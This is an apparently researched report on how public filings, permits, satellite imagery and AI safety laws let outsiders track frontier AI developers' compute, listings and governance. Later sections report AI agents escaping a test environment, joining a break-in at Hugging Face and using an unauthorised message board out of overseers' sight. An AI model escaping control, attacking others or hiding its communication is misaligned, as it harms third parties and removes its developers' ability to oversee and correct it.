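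For the last step, Epoch AI converted the roughly 1.9 GW that OpenAI had disclosed for 2025 into about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, or about 0.9 million per gigawatt. The high case uses an assumed 1.5 million per gigawatt because newer chips do more work per watt. The result also depends on whether "gigawatt" means the power for a whole site or only for its computers.

22V Research expects Anthropic to have more than 30 GW by the end of the decade. Steady growth from 2 GW to 30 GW by the end of 2029 or 2030 would give 3.9–4.7 GW in April 2027, the middle of the period in the example. Both figures are within the range, but the check is only partly independent because 22V based its estimate on announcements of many of the same deals.

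#### What cancellation rights change

Suppose Anthropic used its right to cancel the SpaceX contracts, giving notice on 1 March 2027 and paying until the end of May. It would avoid four months of payments, or $5 billion at the first contract's rate of $1.25 billion a month. If all $120.5 billion of the SpaceX deals were spread evenly over three years, those four months would come to about $13.4 billion. Assuming the $70.7 billion includes these payments, average power in the low case would fall from 3.3 GW to between 2.4 and 3.0 GW.

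The effect is much larger in later years. Up to $40 billion of SpaceX payments in 2028 would be optional under the same assumption. But cancelling would not necessarily leave Anthropic with less computing capacity. Nolan reports that the company plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its own data centres open.

A longer forecast therefore benefits from separate firm and planned totals. Tully counted $630 billion of contracts, of which 70% could not be cancelled, hence the $441 billion in that article's headline. Even under firm contracts, capacity may arrive late, and many of these contracts are for capacity that nobody has built yet. Epoch AI argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on Anthropic's growth, because institutions are willing to lend when suppliers such as Google and Broadcom share some of the risk. Construction and power connections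 may be more likely causes of delay.

Another common mistake is to divide a contract's minimum payment by its maximum capacity. Anthropic announced that its agreement with Amazon would secure "up to" 5 GW. The minimum payment is $110 billion over about ten years, and dividing it by 5 GW gives only $2.2 billion per gigawatt a year. At $10 billion per gigawatt a year, the minimum would buy an average of 1.1 GW. Anthropic expected nearly 1 GW of Amazon's chips by the end of 2026, so the minimum may cover little more than that.

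### Checking data centres from outside

A signed contract does not prove that a data centre exists. Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers database, which it launched in November 2025, estimates the capacity of large sites from images and public records:

- Building permits give the size of the buildings and show when work can begin. Companies often apply through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names, so it is safer to search by address.
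- Air-quality permits list gas turbines and diesel generators, often with their power output, because these machines pollute. If backup generators are meant to run the whole site, their total output gives a rough upper limit on its power use.
- Utility records, including filings with state regulators, may show how many megawatts a site has reserved and when the supply should start.
- Satellite images show how much cooling equipment is in place. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so analysts can count the cooling units, measure their fans and estimate how much power the site can use without overheating.

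These checks can contradict a developer's claims. In January 2026, Elon Musk said that xAI's Colossus 2 was operating at 1 gigawatt. Epoch AI analyzed satellite images and found enough cooling for only about 350 megawatts.

The images show when equipment arrives, but not whether the chips inside are running or which developer is using them. Filings can help identify the tenant. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found 999 filings on EDGAR that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, before Anthropic had published any accounts of its own. The article also cites a filing by the data-centre company TeraWulf about a 401-megawatt lease. A tracker could look for a site of that size in permits and images, then follow its construction.

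### Did filings come before decisions?

The table lists selected cases in which a filing might have warned of a decision. Because the list is incomplete, the share of hits has no statistical meaning.

| Possible signal | What happened next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report, July 2024 | In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing | Hit |
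| Cerebras, an AI chip maker, published a prospectus in September 2024 | It withdrew the prospectus in October 2025 | Miss for a listing within a year |
| xAI had dropped its benefit-corporation status by May 2024 | No later decision has a clear link to the change | Unclear |
| Anthropic submitted a confidential draft prospectus on 1 June 2026 | It listed 171 days later | Hit |
| OpenAI announced a confidential draft on 8 June 2026 | It had not listed by 5 December and reportedly plans to in 2027 | Open |
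| Anthropic warned on 2 November 2026 that it might "imminently" meet a threshold in its safety policy | On 30 November it announced a delay to training its next model | Possible hit |

Confidential drafts are the strongest of these signals because they are expensive to prepare and companies rarely prepare one without serious plans to list. They are much less useful for predicting when a company will list. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its June announcement that the submission gave it "the option to go public". OpenAI submitted its draft at about the same time and will probably list months later.

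OpenAI had announced a search product days before Microsoft's annual report, so even before Microsoft issued its warning, people following the news knew that the companies were starting to compete.

Safety decisions are harder to predict. Rijo reported the new warning about AI research on 3 November, four weeks before Dario Amodei announced the training delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The warning could have been an early sign of the delay, but that is a guess, because Amodei gave improvements to security and alignment as the reason and said that no incident had prompted it.

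The same prospectus led Mowshowitz, a careful reader, to the opposite prediction. On 28 October he concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, beyond letting outside evaluators work inside the company. A little over a month later, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to one model, without waiting for its rivals. The prediction looks wrong, although this short delay is a much smaller step than the industry-wide slowdown Anthropic had discussed.

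Charter changes can be early signs of funding rounds. A Delaware company usually has to amend its charter before it issues a new class of preferred shares, so a tracker who orders a copy of the amendment may learn of the round before the company announces it. The lead time is likely to be short, and the amendment contains little information about what the company will do with the money.

None of the cases here is a clear example of a successful forecast from lobbying subjects. Anthropic listed energy in its lobbying report for April to June 2026, and its prospectus in October revealed a plan for its own data centres. But Anthropic had already announced a $50 billion data-centre project with the company Fluidstack in November 2025, so the lobbying report was not an early sign of its plans to build.

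### Prediction markets and the calendar

Filings can also settle bets. On 6 September 2026, traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave Anthropic an 88.5% chance of listing by 31 October and about a 60% chance of being worth at least $2 trillion after its first day of trading, according to AllMind. Anthropic instead listed on 19 November, and the Associated Press put its value at about $1.75 trillion at the close.

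The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast's probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The two forecasts score 0.78 and 0.36. These two bad scores do not prove that the market was badly calibrated, since events with an 88.5% chance should fail to happen about one time in nine.

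Readers could have ruled out an October listing early by remembering the 15-day wait between a public prospectus and a road show. The last trading day of October was the 30th, so a listing that month was practically impossible once 15 October had passed without a public prospectus. The realistic deadline was earlier, because a road show takes time. Anthropic needed 24 days between its public filing and its listing, and at that pace a 30 October listing would have required a public filing by 6 October.

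A good forecasting question names the document and line that will settle it, as in "Will Anthropic's first 10-K report total revenue above $55 billion for 2026?" The company had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months, so it would need $21.8 billion in the fourth quarter, 28% more than in the third. A threshold of $50 billion would be much less informative, because Anthropic would pass it even if fourth-quarter revenue only matched the third quarter's. The question should also specify what happens if the company files late or later corrects its accounts.

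### Base rates and hindsight

A base rate is how often something happens in similar cases. Historically, about one in five companies that publicly filed for a US listing withdrew, and Dunbar and Foerster (2008) found in *Second Time Lucky?* that only about 9% of the companies that withdrew later returned and listed. This suggests a base rate of about 80% for a company with a public prospectus to list, which can then be adjusted for its finances and the market. The base rate for companies with confidential drafts may be lower, because a company that gives up before publishing may leave no public record.

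Most decisions by frontier developers have no base rate, because there are so few of these developers. If a signal came before a decision in both of the only two known cases, it would have a perfect record, but a signal that is right only 22% of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of being right twice in a row.

Hindsight also makes filings look more predictive than they are, because anyone searching hundreds of pages after a decision can find a sentence that seems to point to it. To avoid this, a tracker can write down the signal, the predicted decision and a deadline before the event, and then count false alarms as well as hits.

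A signal is useful only if it appears more often before the decision than at other times. Suppose 90% of developers about to build a data centre lobby on energy, but so do 80% of those with no such plans. If the chance of a project was 20% beforehand, a lobbying report that lists energy raises it to only about 22%.

### Updating on a late filing

Forecasters should update on a filing only to the extent that it differs from what they already expected. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October confirmed second-quarter revenue of $11.56 billion, but 72 days earlier the press had reported a figure of more than $11.5 billion. Someone who raised a forecast after the press report in August and again after the prospectus in October would have counted the same quarter's revenue twice.

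Leaks reduce how much new information a filing provides on publication. On 21 October Parekh described a leaked draft that already contained the $80.7 billion net loss. The draft gave commitments of $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, compared with $114.5 billion, $110.0 billion and $44.9 billion in the public version. The main difference in those three figures was the additional $13.9 billion for Microsoft.

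The amendment of 2 November put revenue less than 1% above the October reports, but it gave an adjusted margin of 15% instead of 11%. Nolan also found that price cuts and contractual discounts had reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. This is useful for forecasting because the lower prices may continue into the next quarter.

For each figure, it helps to record the end of the period it covers, the day it first became public, and the day a filing confirmed it. A late figure can correct an old estimate and any later forecast that depended on it. If a tracker learns in October that June's capacity was 20% higher than assumed, the estimate for June should rise by 20%. The estimate for October should rise by the same percentage only if it was based on the June estimate and the tracker has seen no newer evidence.

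## Using filings to hold developers to account

Campaigners, journalists and officials use many of the same records as forecasters, but they want to change what a developer does. Finding a revealing document is rarely enough to do that, because most people who find one have no power over the company.

### From a document to a consequence

1. Find the document and save a dated copy.
2. Confirm it with a record that somebody else keeps, and check its period and definitions.
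3. Ask the company. Quote the exact passage and set a deadline. A question about the period behind Anthropic's sworn "$5 billion" could have saved its critics from a wrong conclusion.
4. Publish the finding together with the document, so that others can check it.
5. Take it to a body that can act.

| Body | What it can do | How an outsider starts | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Investigate, demand documents, sue, oppose a charity's restructuring | Letter or online complaint | Often keeps its work confidential |
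| Internal Revenue Service | Tax a nonprofit or end its exemption | Form 13909 | Secrecy rules stop it from reporting the outcome |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Investigate and fine companies that mislead investors | Online tip | Its job is to protect investors, not the wider public |
| Court | Order a company to stop, impose penalties, compel discovery | Lawsuit by someone with a legal right to sue | Slow and expensive |
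| Legislature | Hold hearings, change the law | Letter to members or committee staff | Rarely settles a single case |

### OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would own shares but no longer have control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could challenge the plan because they are responsible for ensuring that a charity's assets serve its stated purpose.

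Not For Private Gain, a coalition of former OpenAI employees, lawyers and AI researchers, wrote to both attorneys general in April 2025. Its name comes from the certificate of incorporation that OpenAI filed in Delaware in 2015, which states that the organisation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". The coalition argued that the nonprofit's control protected the public in a way that money could not replace. It asked the attorneys general to question OpenAI about the plan and to keep the nonprofit in charge.

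The Midas Project is a small watchdog group that checks whether AI companies keep their promises. In June 2025 it and another group published *The OpenAI Files*, which collected evidence from corporate records, court papers and press reports for a wider audience. That August it organised an open letter with seven questions for OpenAI, including whether the company would keep its limits on investors' profits. OpenAI's Forms 990 contributed little to the main argument of either campaign because they did not include the value of the business.

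OpenAI had announced in May that the nonprofit would stay in control, saying it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. It still wanted a conventional share structure, arguing that investors would not otherwise provide enough money to develop advanced AI and that a valuable stake would let the nonprofit do more good. In September, Public Citizen asked the attorneys general to reject the plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake.

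The attorneys general allowed the restructuring in October 2025 in return for 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain (2026) sets out. The most important are:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release.
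- The PBC must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.
- Within a year, a second director must sit only on the nonprofit's board.
- The PBC must publish a report on its mission at least once a year.

The Not For Private Gain coalition checked the concessions against OpenAI's corporate filings. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal, but still contrary to the charitable mission.

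OpenAI had announced the plan itself, so the 2015 certificate served the campaign as a legal argument rather than as a way to discover the plan. The argument mattered because officials could enforce the certificate, and OpenAI needed to avoid a challenge from them. Delaware's attorney general had already told a court in December 2024, months before the coalition's letter, that a review was under way. The campaign probably strengthened the officials' position, but nobody outside their offices can tell how much it contributed to the result.

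### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

As part of its defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, NBC News reported in October 2025. A sheriff's deputy delivered one to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. Calvin said OpenAI asked for private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had talked to about its restructuring.

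Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were working with Musk. Both groups denied that Musk funded them. The brief made some questions to Encode reasonable, but it is less clear how messages about a state bill related to Musk's claims. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

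A small group may need to pay a lawyer even if it has nothing to hide. Johnston also said insurers had refused to cover The Midas Project after the subpoena. A group planning this kind of work would be wise to arrange insurance before publishing, keep clear records of its funding, and assume that the other side's lawyers may one day read its emails.

### What outsiders could check after a year

In its September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain went through 20 provisions of the agreements and gave each one a status:

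| Status | Provisions |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain, or not yet due | 3 |

The coalition could confirm only a quarter of them. "Presumed compliant" mostly means the coalition found no sign of a breach. For example, OpenAI's leaders must meet the attorneys general regularly, but nothing about those meetings is public. The contract that gives the safety committee its approval rights and the agreement on resources for the nonprofit are also secret. If OpenAI publishes a prospectus, the exhibits may include both contracts.

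The best evidence that the oversight works is trial testimony from Musk's lawsuit. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody had resisted. His testimony shows that the committee uses its power, but not which models it delayed or why.

The coalition's main worry is a cyberattack by OpenAI's models. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents escaped from a test environment and took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. This is partly why the coalition lists OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission.

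That inference is weak. The attack is strong evidence of poor security, but directors who thought only of the mission could have failed in the same way. The minutes and messages that would show what they considered are not public. The coalition doesn't know whether anyone had told the safety committee about the earlier warning signs, and it wants OpenAI to disclose this in its first annual report.

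The evidence on staffing is more direct but also incomplete. The coalition found no sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help the committee, whose members are all part-time directors. By September, OpenAI had also not named the second nonprofit-only director, though it had until late October to do so. The two directors it added in July sit on both boards.

Other campaigners have used evidence from the Musk trial. According to Economic Security Project, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI wrote to California's attorney general, citing evidence from the case that OpenAI's leaders had considered its structure in terms of personal gain.

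Officials elsewhere acted because of the attack itself. In August, attorneys general from 15 states, not including California or Delaware, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about it (State attorneys general, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) followed with a subpoena three weeks later. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that a separate group of attorneys general had already begun a broader investigation in June, and that OpenAI said it was cooperating. No filing seems to have prompted the August letter or the subpoena, but officials can use both to obtain documents that filings don't contain.

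### xAI's gas turbines

xAI opened a data centre in South Memphis, Tennessee, in June 2024 and powered it partly with gas turbines. That August the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm, wrote to the county health department that it believed 18 were running without a permit, according to Data Center Dynamics. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025.

The law centre then obtained aerial photographs showing 35 turbines on the site in March 2025. Local officials maintained that only 15 were in use. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) reported that thermal images from April showed heat coming from nearly all the turbines on the site. The county held that the turbines did not need a permit, according to Floodlight's *A different set of rules*.

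The county approved the 15 turbines in July 2025, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). xAI removed the unpermitted ones only after the approval, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*. The campaign had exposed the extra turbines but had not stopped the permit.

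By then xAI was planning a larger plant a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, for its second data centre, Colossus 2. Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company in July 2025 that it needed no permit, because the turbines sat on trailers and would stay for less than 12 months. The number then grew quickly:

| Date | Turbines in Southaven | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | 18 | Aerial photographs |
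| 3 January 2026 | 27 | Aerial photographs |
| May 2026 | 46 | Mississippi Today |
| June 2026 | 59 | The plaintiffs' lawyers |
| July 2026 | 69 | Mississippi Today, on a state order |

The civil rights organisation NAACP sued in April 2026. Under the Clean Air Act, members of the public can sue a polluter, usually after giving 60 days' notice, and the NAACP filed on the 60th day. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) relies heavily on emails from xAI's consultants to the regulator. The emails listed the turbine models, their arrival dates and the pollution controls on each type. In November, for instance, the consultants wrote that all the turbines of two types were operating.

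The photographs and emails support each other because they come from different people. The missing permit is significant because the plaintiffs could use this evidence to show that the turbines were there, and could argue that the law required a permit. The plaintiffs estimate that the 27 turbines could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, almost seven times the 250 tons at which a plant normally needs the strictest kind of permit.

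Reports of the case differ on the number of turbines. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) found that one outlet cited 27 and another at least 35. The higher figure matches the earlier count in Memphis.

### What regulators and courts did about the turbines

Wittenberg (2026) reported in *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* that Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines for Southaven on 10 March 2026, a week after an xAI official discussed the project at the White House. The permit did not cover the temporary turbines. According to Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*, the state set dates in July for xAI to retire all 69 temporary turbines, but let 13 run beyond the original 12 months because the permanent ones were late. The last must stop by 14 July 2027. xAI said it was removing the temporary turbines rapidly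 and spending millions of dollars to reduce noise.

In June the Justice Department took xAI's side in a lawsuit about air pollution, filing *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*. According to ESG Dive, a defence official testified that the lawsuit threatened national security because the military uses Grok models trained at Colossus 2. The case thus produced sworn evidence of how much the Pentagon values Grok, information that the contract databases do not record.

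Judge Debra Brown let the federal government join the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI over its gas turbines in Mississippi, but did not let the government end the case (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). On 30 October the judge also refused xAI's request to dismiss the lawsuit, ruling that turbines on trailers are not "mobile sources" exempt from permits. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that the judge accepted that the state had told xAI it didn't need a permit, but found that this did not bind the court. The judge has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

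SpaceX's prospectus contributed almost nothing to these results because it became public after the lawsuit began. According to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*, the prospectus did disclose plans to spend $2.8 billion on turbines over three years, including $2 billion on mobile ones, and a risk that losing permits could hurt the AI business. The article also says the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had found xAI in violation of federal law. That seems too strong, since the EPA restated in January 2026 that such turbines need permits but, according to the Senate committee's release, had taken no action against xAI.

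The emails to the regulator played a much bigger role. The campaign began with people watching the sites, and the emails turned the campaigners' suspicions into a dated list of machines that a court could use.

The possible penalty is small for a company of this size, at most $124,426 a day for each violation. That comes to about $32 million for a single violation lasting from 1 August 2025, when the first turbines arrived, to the day of the lawsuit. Anthropic pays SpaceX more than that every day, roughly $41 million, for computing capacity. A court could count several violations, which would raise the total considerably, but an order to switch off the turbines would probably cost xAI more.

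### What AI safety laws add

Cameras can detect a developer's turbines but not how it tests its models, and most filings contain little information about that testing. Neither Form 990 nor Form 10-K requires a developer to report which dangerous abilities it tested for, what it found or who could have stopped a release. Three laws partly fill this gap.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as agreed at signing | EU AI Act |
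|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers, on similar terms | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must publish | A safety framework; a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments | A safety framework | A summary of the training data |
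| What goes only to officials | Serious incidents, within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | Serious incidents; technical documents on request |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A safety framework explains how a company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks, so breaking a promise in one can lead to a fine. The company may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. If an incident poses an immediate risk of death or serious injury, the deadline for reporting it to the authorities falls to 24 hours.

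In Europe, many developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. They send their full safety framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. They have to publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce risks.

Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a serious incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI probably had to report the Hugging Face attack only if it fell into this second category, and any report would have been confidential. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its own role on 21 July. OpenAI's agents had been using an unauthorised message board since 12 May, 70 days before the company's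 announcement.

### Compliance in 2026

The first public dispute over SB 53 came in February 2026, when The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber abilities as high. It replied that the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. This is roughly what the law's supporters hoped for, because an outsider could compare OpenAI's published framework with its published report on the model. The dispute also shows that holding a developer to its framework depends heavily on how clearly the framework is written.

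In May OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code. Not For Private Gain compared it with the company's older, voluntary Preparedness Framework and found it weaker in several ways:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models with critical abilities | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
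| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

OpenAI still has the older framework, but only a breach of the newer one exposes it to fines. Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. A tracker who wants to know what a developer can be punished for should read the compliance document, then list any further promises in the voluntary policy.

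OpenAI was supposed to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached a critical ability level. The coalition says OpenAI rated its model Astra critical for cyber abilities when it had not updated the framework since April 2025. OpenAI announced in August that it would add safeguards and revise the framework, and that it was slowing training in the meantime.

### Should developers have to disclose more?

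Companies object that overlapping laws cost money and take safety staff away from their work. This is a serious concern for small developers, but SB 53's most extensive requirements start at $500 million in revenue. OpenAI wrote a single framework for California and the EU, so each extra law may add fairly little cost if legislators keep the requirements similar.

A better objection is that a detailed account of how a model escaped, or of what it can do with a virus, might help attackers. Reporting such details only to officials reduces this risk, but then the public has to trust that the officials read the reports and act on them. Developers can sometimes publish after a delay. OpenAI released a technical report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, five weeks after admitting its role, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation the same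 day.

Critics of disclosure laws also expect companies to file boilerplate. The Frontier Governance Framework gives them some support, since lawyers have a reason to weaken any promise that can lead to a fine. One remedy is to require facts instead of promises: the number of people working on oversight, the dates on which a committee delayed a model, and the names of outside testers. Not For Private Gain asks for figures of this kind in OpenAI's annual report so readers can compare years. A company can still choose flattering numbers, but it is easier to prove a number false than a vague sentence.

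Mining offers some evidence that disclosure can change behaviour. Since 2010, US law has required listed companies that own mines to include their safety records in their SEC reports, although the same records were already on a government website. Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not report to the SEC. After the change, safety citations and injuries fell by more than a tenth relative to the other mines, while output per worker fell by about 1%.

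This result supports putting safety information where investors will see it, and gives an idea of the cost. But government inspectors visit mines and record violations and injuries in a standard way, while AI developers mostly test their own models and choose their own measures. A similar rule for AI developers would first need an agreed list of what to count and someone independent to count it.
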